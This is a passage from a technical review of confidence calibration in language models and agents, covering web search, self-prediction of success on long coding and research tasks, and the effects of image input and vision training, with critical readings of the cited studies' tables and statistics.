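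More searching didn't reduce calibration error as reliably as better searching. Chen and colleagues tested two gpt-oss models at three levels of reasoning effort and observed that calibration error tended to fall as effort rose. With the neural engine, the 20-billion-parameter model's error fell from 36.3 at low effort to 27.8 at high effort. The 120-billion-parameter model didn't follow this pattern. With keyword search, it went from 2 searches per question to 19 and its accuracy tripled, from 9.5% to 28.7%, but its calibration error rose from 43.6 to 46.5.

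Reading more of each document had little effect on calibration either. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6% but its calibration error stayed at about 54, so its confidence probably rose about as much as its accuracy.

All the BrowseComp-Plus agents could search, so these results measure the effect of search quality. They can't show how the same models would have been calibrated without search.

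### Chatbots with and without browsing

For *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) wrote 289 hard questions about facts on the Chinese web and used them to test 15 models without browsing and nine search products. They conclude that adding search increases calibration error, and cite DeepSeek-R1's results. Without browsing, the model answered 23.2% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 59 points. DeepSeek's chatbot in "deep think" mode, with search switched on, answered 7.6% correctly and had a calibration error of 65 points.

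Search did hurt the model here, but it probably didn't make the model more confident. If nearly all the answers were overconfident, as such large errors suggest, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus calibration error. By this estimate, confidence fell about 9 points, from 82% without search to 73% with it. Accuracy fell by almost 16 points, so the calibration error grew. Zhou, Leon and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages overrode knowledge the model already had.

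In DeepSeek's other pair, by contrast, the error was lower with search, at 66 points for the chatbot's standard mode and 72 for DeepSeek-V3 without browsing, although the standard mode was less accurate. Across the table, the error averages 67 points for the models without browsing and 49 for the search products. OpenAI's Deep Research had both the highest accuracy, 42.9%, and the lowest error, 9 points.

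These averages don't show that search improves calibration, because the products use different models and do different amounts of work. DeepSeek's chatbot searched once per question, while Deep Research searched repeatedly. Another problem is that the grading prompt records 100% confidence when a response states none, so a system that doesn't state its confidence looks overconfident whenever it makes a mistake.

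### Larger models with search on and off

More recent tests run larger models on the same questions with and without search. They cover only search, so the finding that code makes a model less confident in its mistakes still rests on the pilot study's 3-billion-parameter model.

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper since updated with experiments from August 2026, comes closest to the comparison that the pilot study lacks. Kale asked four commercial models 783 factual questions whose answers predate their training cutoffs, and had them state their confidence each time:

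| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | ECE, off | ECE, on | Brier, off | Brier, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The figures can't support Kale's conclusion that search makes all four models systematically overconfident. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, because even a model that is always 100% confident is overconfident only by its error rate. GPT-5 got 9.3% of the questions wrong with search, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.093 of its ECE of 0.17. The other three models also have an ECE above their error rate with search.

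The Brier scores are even stranger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 with search, but it would have scored 0.132 if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. It must therefore have given low confidence to many right answers. At 86.8% accuracy, a score of 0.41 implies an average confidence of at most 72%, which would make the model underconfident by at least about 15 points.

The published counts are also inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy with search implies 73 wrong answers, but the paper's breakdown of the questions on which it searched lists 131. The accuracy gains are large and agree with other work, but the calibration results shouldn't count as evidence until someone reconciles the tables.

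Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured abstention instead of stated confidence. They wrote multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training cutoffs, and included the option "not enough information to answer". Two of their five models, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, answered in a single step both with and without search, so comparing the two conditions isolates the effect of search reasonably well.

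| Model | Search | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 37% | about 49% | about 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 83% | 14% | about 3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Off | 24% | about 70% | about 7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | On | 83% | 16% | about 1% |

Search reduced both abstentions and mistakes. When these models searched and still didn't get the right answer, they usually declined. They could apparently tell when a search had failed, which Xuan and colleagues' explanation suggests is difficult. But the task made this easier, because the option to decline was always visible and the questions had short answers taken directly from news articles. Each model also answered each question only once.

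Forecasting offers a harder test, because no page contains the answer yet. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to predict the outcomes of 150 betting markets at five points in each market's life. The models gave each event a probability with and without web search, and the search tool was restricted to pages from before the forecast date. Lee and colleagues compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price:

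skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A skill of zero means the model did as well as the market, and a negative skill means it did worse. Search raised overall skill for all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. Claude Opus 4.5's skill rose from −0.59 to −0.07, so its Brier score went from 59% worse than the market's to 7% worse. But search lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time.

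The effect of search depended more on the subject than on the timing. Search helped every model on economic data and sports but hurt seven of the ten on politics. On politics, GPT-5.2 scored −0.005 without search, almost matching the market, and −0.484 with it. Each subject had only 30 markets and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so a few surprising results could account for some of these differences.

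The Brier score also improves when a model has better information, so these gains needn't mean better calibration. Lee and colleagues cite *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) as evidence that search can improve calibration, but that paper tested whether models could label scientific claims with the right level of confidence. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on this task from 48.7% to 89.3%, but a model can look up how certain a scientific claim is and still misjudge its own chance of being right.

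## Can an agent tell whether it will succeed at a long task?

An agent can tell only to a limited extent whether it will succeed at a long task. Agents usually overestimate their chance of success, often by 30 percentage points or more. On some kinds of work, their confidence after finishing still separates successes from failures fairly well, but estimates made partway through do this much less well.

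A short factual question has one answer, which is right or wrong. Fixing a bug can take dozens of steps, and each one depends on the files, error messages and search results that earlier steps left behind. Tools can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's judgment. Only the final state counts, so an agent can still fix the bug after a wrong turn, and it can fail a test it never saw even if all its changes were sensible.

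### How confidence in single steps adds up

Suppose a task needs twenty steps, every step has a 98% chance of being right, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are right is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

Errors in per-step confidence compound in the same way. If an agent states 98% confidence at each of twenty steps but has only a 95% chance of being right at each, its stated confidence implies a 67% chance of getting every step right. The actual chance is 36%, so a 3-point error per step becomes a 31-point error over the task.

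Multiplying the steps' success rates works only if the steps are independent, and in real tasks they aren't. Suppose each of twenty steps is right 98% of the time. If an early misunderstanding spoils all twenty steps in 2% of runs and the other runs are flawless, 98% of runs succeed. If no run contains more than one mistake, the failure rates add up to 40%, so only 60% of runs succeed. Agents can also repair their mistakes. If the steps are independent and the agent repairs half of its mistakes, 82% of runs succeed.

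Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes a more troublesome kind of dependence, in which a confidently wrong action can return a misleading result that makes the agent more certain at the next step. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file may find code that seems to confirm its theory. Its per-step confidence would then rise as its chance of success fell. Mao argues for this mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. This risk is one reason to ask an agent directly for the probability that the whole task will succeed.

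### Before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The paper used three frontier models of the time, and runs lasted up to about 15 minutes. A second agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the task, made the estimates.

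Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. During the work, it read the run so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code changes), again without running the tests. In another version of the review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
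|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
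| ECE, after looking for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models were far too confident at all these stages, and seeing the finished patch didn't help them tell good patches from bad ones. Each model's AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before, and Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent initially gave itself a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting it couldn't look up. It then gave the finished patch an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

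The evidence that reviewing a patch makes discrimination *worse* is weak. GPT's 95% confidence interval for AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. AUROC moved in the same direction for all three models, but that would happen by chance one time in four if each were equally likely to rise or fall.

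Ownership bias, which makes chat models more confident in answers attributed to them, doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 cases, GPT and Gemini were both more confident in GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%.

The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. Confidence fell on successful runs as well as failed ones, and the averages for the two stayed within 5 points of each other, so the drop did little to show which runs would fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes, by 46 points compared with 38 on failures. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it solved only 22 tasks.

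Three-quarters of the way through the work, GPT's ECE was 0.19, lower than before it started or after it finished. Its estimates had fallen closer to its success rate, but they were no better at distinguishing failures from successes, with an AUROC of only 0.53.

### Better calibration without better information

The prompt to look for bugs reduced ECE for all three models, by 0.12 to 0.13. For example, a patch for the Open Library website that ultimately failed had added a field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that a later function would leave the field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

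This prompt could also lower ECE by making a model less confident about every patch, good or bad. Kaddour and colleagues checked by comparing how far confidence fell on each kind. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the prompt added no useful information. Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models may have found real faults, but the difference between good and bad patches was not statistically significant for either model.

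For GPT, a simple correction worked better than the prompt. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to known outcomes and replaces a confidence score s with

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

This reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 because the original estimates contained so little information. When s barely predicts success, the best value of a is close to zero, and the formula gives nearly every patch the same probability, about 35%. That is also GPT's success rate, so ECE falls almost to zero. As long as a is positive, the patches keep their order, so AUROC stays at 0.58 and the formula hardly helps a developer decide which patches to accept.

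The figure of 0.01 probably also reflects fitting and testing on the same tasks. On 100 new tasks, the observed success rate would differ from the true rate by about 4 percentage points on average through chance alone.

Stating 35% for every patch would give a Brier score of 0.23, which is better than GPT's 0.40 after an ordinary review and 0.31 after looking for bugs. Gemini and Claude also scored worse than a constant estimate at their own success rates, whichever way they were asked.

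### Does confidence improve as the work goes on?

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success as they worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems. The models gave a new estimate after every tool call, up to 70 calls. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

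The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first raised their AUROC. Then their confidence slowly rose on the tasks they went on to fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting point. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

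Confidence fell during the work in Kaddour and colleagues' study but often rose in Barkan and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Kaddour and colleagues prompted a second agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that had chosen the approach. The tasks and models also differed. A falling estimate therefore isn't a reliable warning of failure unless someone has tested it with the same prompt and kind of agent.

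Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. The results of earlier contracts stayed in the model's input. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 still learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, but GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' decisions made sense given their own estimates, so their poor choices came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

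Agents predict their success better on research questions, at least at the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model tried each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, it was about 0.60, and none of the token-probability measures did better. Even 90% of the way through, every measure was below 0.70.

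Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. An agent may state 70% while following a lead that it drops two steps later, so the 70% has little to do with its final answer. The researchers searched the runs for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one change of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence correlated only weakly with success before the last change of direction, and more strongly afterwards.

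Command-line tasks fit this explanation. In these tasks, an agent's actions alter files and make it harder to start over. The agents changed direction much less often there. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks, AUROC for the three models tested was already between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end.

These figures are far better than the AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for reviewers of finished patches. Part of the difference may be that a command-line agent runs programs and sees the output, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code.

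Good discrimination didn't make the research agents well calibrated. They answered 31% of the questions correctly, but their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end. Their answers were more likely to be correct when their confidence was higher, but the confidence itself was much too high, which is the reverse of GPT's problem after Platt scaling. Knowing which answers are more likely to be correct is enough for some decisions. Li and colleagues compared restarting a task when final confidence was below 90% with making the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three question sets.

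Evidence from much longer tasks is mostly descriptive. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a GPT-5 agent worked on AI research problems for up to 24 hours and beat the existing methods it was given in 1 of 15 runs. The paper lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the agent's recurring failures, but this is an observation of its behavior, not a measurement of its calibration.

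### Long runs and hard tasks

A confidence score can predict failure without reflecting any judgment by the agent. Matsnev (2026) found this in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, which tested ways to make agents ask about vague requests. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two test sets and had agents score their confidence in the next action and how much the request left open. Agents had to ask for clarification if the second score reached 0.5.

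Separating the two numbers makes sense, because a single low confidence score could mean either that the task is hard or that the request is unclear. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the share of vague requests on which GPT-5.1 asked for clarification rose from 26% to 48%, and 94% of the tasks it asked about were in fact vague. On shopping tasks, it still asked for clarification on only 11% of the vague requests. Average success over all models and test sets fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the new one. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra work of assessing uncertainty, but with about 2,500 runs per prompt, a difference this small could be chance.

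GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step was too high on all five test sets and with all three prompts, with ECE ranging from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev also multiplied the confidences from all the steps of a run into one score, as the compounding rule suggests, and then replaced the stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. These are the AUROCs for predicting success with the simplest prompt:

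| Score | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) | REAL (copies of real websites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of stated confidences | 0.909 | 0.781 | 0.503 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.916 | 0.712 | 0.540 |
| 1 ÷ number of steps | 0.957 | 0.735 | 0.529 |

On ALFWorld, multiplying random numbers for each step predicted success as well as multiplying the agent's stated confidences did. Because each number is below 1, the product shrinks with every step. An agent that always states 90% scores 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.04 after 30. Failed ALFWorld runs tend to be long, so the score mostly reflected the number of steps. On WebShop, the agent's actual confidences added some information.

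Matsnev's written formula takes the geometric mean of the confidences, which would remove most of this effect, but the results fit a plain product. The random score has an ECE of 0.565 on ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time. The ECE would be this close to the success rate if nearly all the scores were close to zero. The geometric mean of many random numbers is about 0.37.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found a similar effect with a 7-billion-parameter agent in three simulated environments. A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, compared with 0.46 to 0.58 for the agent's stated confidence before any special training.

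Differences in difficulty between tasks can also inflate AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent tried ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 90% chance of success and every run of the second a 10% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it uses no information about individual runs.

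In the collections of runs studied, more than 99.93% of the success-failure pairs used to compute the usual AUROC matched runs from different tasks or different models. Early predictors had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55 when the comparison included only runs of the same task by the same model. Prediction improved later in the run and was better for weaker agents.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps a developer choose what to delegate or where to spend more computing power. But to decide whether to stop a run that has already started, the developer needs to know whether that particular attempt is going badly. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that early stopping is worthwhile only when AUROC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. Li and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but they pool different questions, so some of that may come from agents recognizing which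 questions are hard.

### Does the agent hold information it doesn't state?

Probes of question-answering models had already found signs of likely mistakes that didn't show in the models' replies. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) applied the idea to agents in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* They ran three open coding models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on command-line, database and Python tasks of up to ten turns. For each run, they recorded the model's hidden state at the end of every action, averaged these states, and compressed the average to 64 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from those numbers whether the run had succeeded.

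On tasks left out of training, this probe's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and those of the average token probability from 0.45 to 0.70. In all nine combinations of model and task type, the best AUROC and Brier score came from either this probe or another based on how the hidden states changed during the run. The hidden states therefore contain information about success that token probabilities don't.

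In the same experiments, recalibrated token probability for DeepSeek-Coder on Python tasks was also well calibrated (ECE 0.002) but barely distinguished successes from failures (AUROC 0.52). Its Brier score was 0.230, almost exactly the score from predicting the model's overall success rate of 35.6% for every task.

Mammen and colleagues didn't compare the probes with stated confidence, so their results can't show that the agents had information they could have stated but didn't. Hathidara's experiments come closer to showing this. Before training, the entropy of the agent's token probabilities (how spread out they are) predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence in all three environments. Most of that advantage remained after Hathidara adjusted for step number and output length.

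Hathidara then trained the agent by rewarding stated confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task. In live ALFWorld runs, the agent became better at recognizing from its first step which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text games, training did make the agent better at telling such attempts apart during their first few steps.

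A probe may likewise be detecting the difficulty of the task. It is trained on hundreds of runs labeled as successes or failures, so it can learn that a certain kind of database query usually fails even if nothing in the model represents the chance of failure. Mammen and colleagues used one run per task, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could separate them because they had repeated runs of the same task. Early in a run, their hidden-state probes were barely better than chance at predicting which of those attempts would fail.

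## Does calibration carry over to images and sound, and does adding them harm calibration on text?

When a question is given as a picture instead of text, most models get more answers wrong but stay almost as confident, so their calibration usually gets worse. It is less clear whether training on pictures also harms calibration on text questions, because two studies of the same pair of models disagree sharply. For sound, most of the evidence concerns discrimination, not calibration.

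### How a language model learns to see

Many models that accept images have three parts, as *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes for Llama 3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, an adapter converts those lists into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 put the converted picture into the prompt as extra tokens, while Llama 3.2 feeds it in through attention layers.

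The developers of LLaVA, an open vision model, trained it in two stages (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Unveiling Uncertainty*). They first trained only the adapter, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen. They then trained the adapter and the language model together on instructions about images.

The adapter stage can't affect calibration on text, because text questions don't pass through the adapter. The model answers them with the same weights as before, so it gives the same probabilities. The joint stage changes those weights, so it can improve or harm calibration on text.

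A developer can avoid the risk by training only the adapter. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) added an adapter of about 50 million parameters to a frozen text model of 743 billion parameters. The combined model scored 71.4% on MMMU, which tests college-level questions about images, but it didn't acquire skills missing from the adapter's training data, such as comparing two images. *Projector Is All You Train* (2026), which gave models 3D scans as input, found that joint training lowered their language scores overall.

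Freezing a language model's original weights doesn't protect its calibration on text if the text also passes through new layers. *Flamingo* (2022) added trainable layers between the frozen ones. These layers have no effect at first, but training them can change the model's output.

### Text questions after vision training

Chen and colleagues made an early direct test. They compared four text models with related vision models on multiple-choice text questions, reading confidence from the models' probabilities. These are the results on MMLU:

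| Text model → vision model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-7B | 37.5% → 42.1% | 58.9% → 64.0% | 0.213 → 0.224 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-13B | 41.4% → 43.1% | 66.7% → 73.9% | 0.253 → 0.308 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat → LLaVA-Llama-2 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 66.7% → 63.6% | 0.267 → 0.229 |
| Qwen-7B → Qwen-VL-Chat | 42.4% → 50.0% | 55.0% → 59.9% | 0.134 → 0.099 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that vision training didn't significantly worsen calibration on text. That fairly describes the average, since mean ECE over these four pairs and five sets of questions went from 0.105 to 0.107. But ECE fell on all five sets for the Llama 2 pair and rose on four of the five for the Vicuna-13B pair. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the Vicuna-13B pair's ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.177.

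The study used random subsets of each dataset and includes no significance test. The accuracies on OpenBookQA are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which fits a sample of 500 questions. With 500 questions, chance would typically change the difference between two models' overconfidence gaps by about 3 points. The gap for the Vicuna-13B pair rose by 11 points, which is unlikely to be noise.

Comparing Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-7B doesn't isolate the effect of vision, because Qwen-VL-Chat also had chat training, which often raises ECE in text-only models. The comparison does show that a model can become much less accurate while its calibration worsens only slightly. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy was 19 points lower than Qwen-7B's and its confidence was 21 points lower, so ECE rose only from 0.088 to 0.102. All eight models date from 2023.

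*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) retested Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-7B on text questions from MMLU and ARC and found far more damage. Accuracy fell from 53.9% for Vicuna to 39.8% for LLaVA, and ECE rose from 0.201 to 0.420. With two other ways of measuring confidence, ECE rose less, from 0.071 to 0.120 and from 0.092 to 0.162.

The two studies disagree about accuracy as well as calibration. In Chen and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-7B scored 42.1% on MMLU and 78.5% on ARC, beating Vicuna-7B on both. Any average of those two scores would be above 39.8%, so the two studies must have used different prompts or scoring. Chen and colleagues' scores may also be too low, since they report 43.1% on MMLU for LLaVA-13B, while *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports 51.7%. The damage a study finds therefore depends heavily on how it asks the questions, and neither study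 settles whether LLaVA-7B is worse than Vicuna-7B on text.

Kim and colleagues attribute LLaVA's poor calibration on text questions to the missing image, since LLaVA was trained to answer with an image in its input. Their test gives this explanation little support. When they added a helpful generated image to each text question, LLaVA's ECE fell only from 0.420 to 0.395. Blank images also didn't reproduce the gains from their repair method. The changes to the model's weights, or a prompt that suited Vicuna better, are more likely causes.

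They also compared Qwen2.5-7B, which had an ECE of 0.034, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which had an ECE of 0.078. Here too, the vision model had instruction tuning that the text model lacked.

Other studies measured only accuracy on text. *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Mistral lost accuracy on most text tests after visual instruction tuning, with large drops in grade-school math. Mixing text into the training data helps, as the theory of local loss optimality would suggest. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a study of Basque, making 17% of the training examples text-only reduced the drop in text accuracy, but a considerable part of the drop remained.

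The damage may also appear only after repeated training. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and Vanschoren (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro-7B, a model that reads and generates images with one set of weights. One round of training with LoRA adapters harmed none of the untrained abilities they tested. After three rounds in a row, perplexity on general text was 10 to 100 times the original model's. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss had risen by between 2.3 and 4.6. Poor calibration alone would rarely raise the loss that much, so the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

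### Fine-tuning on images reverses the direction of the error

Chen and colleagues also tested vision models on questions about images, before and after the stage that trains the language model. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, LLaVA-13B changed as follows:

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training the adapter | 63.6% | 42.3% | −21 points | 0.235 |
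| After joint fine-tuning | 74.1% | 83.6% | +10 points | 0.101 |

ECE fell by more than half, but the model went from underconfident to overconfident, which ECE doesn't show because it ignores the direction of an error. The direction matters to a user who checks low-confidence answers by hand, because underconfidence leads them to check correct answers unnecessarily, while overconfidence lets wrong answers through unchecked.

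The same reversal occurred on nearly every test. With only the adapter trained, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaVA models were underconfident on all seven image tests. After joint fine-tuning, each was overconfident on six of the seven. In all 14 LLaVA comparisons, fine-tuning raised confidence by more than it raised accuracy. On MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, LLaVA-13B's confidence rose from 18% to 47% while its accuracy fell from 29% to 26%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless suggested that changes in calibration may not be directly tied to fine-tuning, after seeing ECE rise in some comparisons and fall in others. But whether ECE improved depended on how underconfident the model had been beforehand.

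The fine-tuned models almost never admitted ignorance unless the prompt invited them to. Chen and colleagues counted a question as known if a model answered it correctly ten times out of ten. On MMBench, LLaVA-7B declined no questions until the prompt invited it to, and then it declined 27% of those it didn't reliably know and 7% of those it did. On PathVQA, which uses medical pathology images, the figures were 59% and 48%, so the invitation mostly made the model more reluctant to answer any question.

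### The same content as text and as a picture

Image questions are often harder than text questions, so comparing two unrelated tests reveals little about how input format affects calibration. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, used IsoBench, which presents each problem as text and as an image. A function appears as a formula or a plot, a network as a table of numbers or a drawing, and a chess position as a list of moves or a board. The models reasoned step by step and then stated their confidence.

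| Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, picture | ECE, text | ECE, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89.7% | 79.5% | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| o4-mini | 88.8% | 78.1% | 0.058 | 0.110 |
| o1 | 87.2% | 69.0% | 0.109 | 0.265 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 75.2% | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.200 | 0.431 |
| InternVL3 78B | 76.8% | 54.1% | 0.198 | 0.412 |

ECE was higher with pictures than with text for 12 of the 14 models. If nearly all the calibration error is overconfidence, Qwen2.5-VL 72B's confidence was about 98% with text and 97% with pictures, while its accuracy fell by 25 points. GPT-4.1's confidence fell by about 2 points and its accuracy by 11. The models mostly did not lower their confidence enough to reflect how badly they read the pictures.

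OpenAI's o3 is one of the two exceptions, and its higher calibration error with text comes partly from underconfidence. It solved 99.3% of the math problems written as formulas, with an ECE of 0.075. Because it got only 0.7% of them wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.007 of that ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence.

AUROC over the whole benchmark was also lower with pictures for 13 of the 14 models; for GPT-4.1, it fell from 0.773 to 0.569. Part of this decline comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, which can inflate AUROC here as they do for agents. With text, the stronger models solve nearly all the math problems but only about half of the chess problems. Within the math problems, AUROC was higher with pictures for seven models and lower for the other seven.

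Xuan and colleagues also moved the question itself into the picture. In the standard version of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, the model reads the question as text and looks at an image. In the vision-only version, a single image contains everything. ECE rose for all 14 models:

| Model | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, vision-only | ECE, standard | ECE, vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 67.6% | 0.047 | 0.077 |
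| o1 | 70.4% | 64.4% | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 59.5% | 0.321 | 0.373 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 49.7% | 0.392 | 0.431 |
| InternVL3 78B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 0.387 | 0.496 |

Across the 14 models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points and ECE rose by 5.9, because the models didn't lower their confidence to match the drop in accuracy. Average AUROC stayed the same, so their confidence still ranked their answers as well as before.

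*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) offers a possible reason. It varied the visual analysis that Qwen3-VL-8B writes before stating its confidence, and in roughly two-thirds of cases the probabilities of the different confidence scores hardly changed. If stated confidence depends so little on that analysis, a poor reading of the picture won't lower it.

### Do models that reason with images do better?

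Xuan and colleagues grouped the models as ordinary instruction-tuned models, models that reason in text, and two models, o3 and o4-mini, that also use images in their reasoning. They conclude that visual reasoning makes confidence more reliable. The best evidence is the contrast between o3 and o1, both from OpenAI. Their ECEs were close on the text version of IsoBench (0.081 for o3 and 0.109 for o1) but far apart on the picture version (0.037 for o3 and 0.265 for o1).

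With only two such models, both closed and both from OpenAI, nobody outside the company can tell whether visual reasoning or some other part of their training made the difference. Visual reasoning was also not enough to make o4-mini well calibrated. Its ECE was 0.388 on MathVista and 0.327 on MathVision, two sets of visual math problems.

Reasoning in text has a less consistent effect. Kimi-VL comes in an instruction-tuned version and a "Thinking" version of the same size. The Thinking version had a lower ECE on MMMU-Pro (0.433 against 0.492) but a higher one on IsoBench's pictures (0.462 against 0.411).

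A picture can also be the *better* input. Kim and colleagues gave LLaVA-7B everyday photographs with questions about them. They then replaced each photograph with a description that LLaVA had written, and finally with a new picture that an image generator had made from the description:

| Input | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 88.3% | 0.088 |
| Written description | 72.3% | 0.254 |
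| Picture made from the description | 84.4% | 0.149 |

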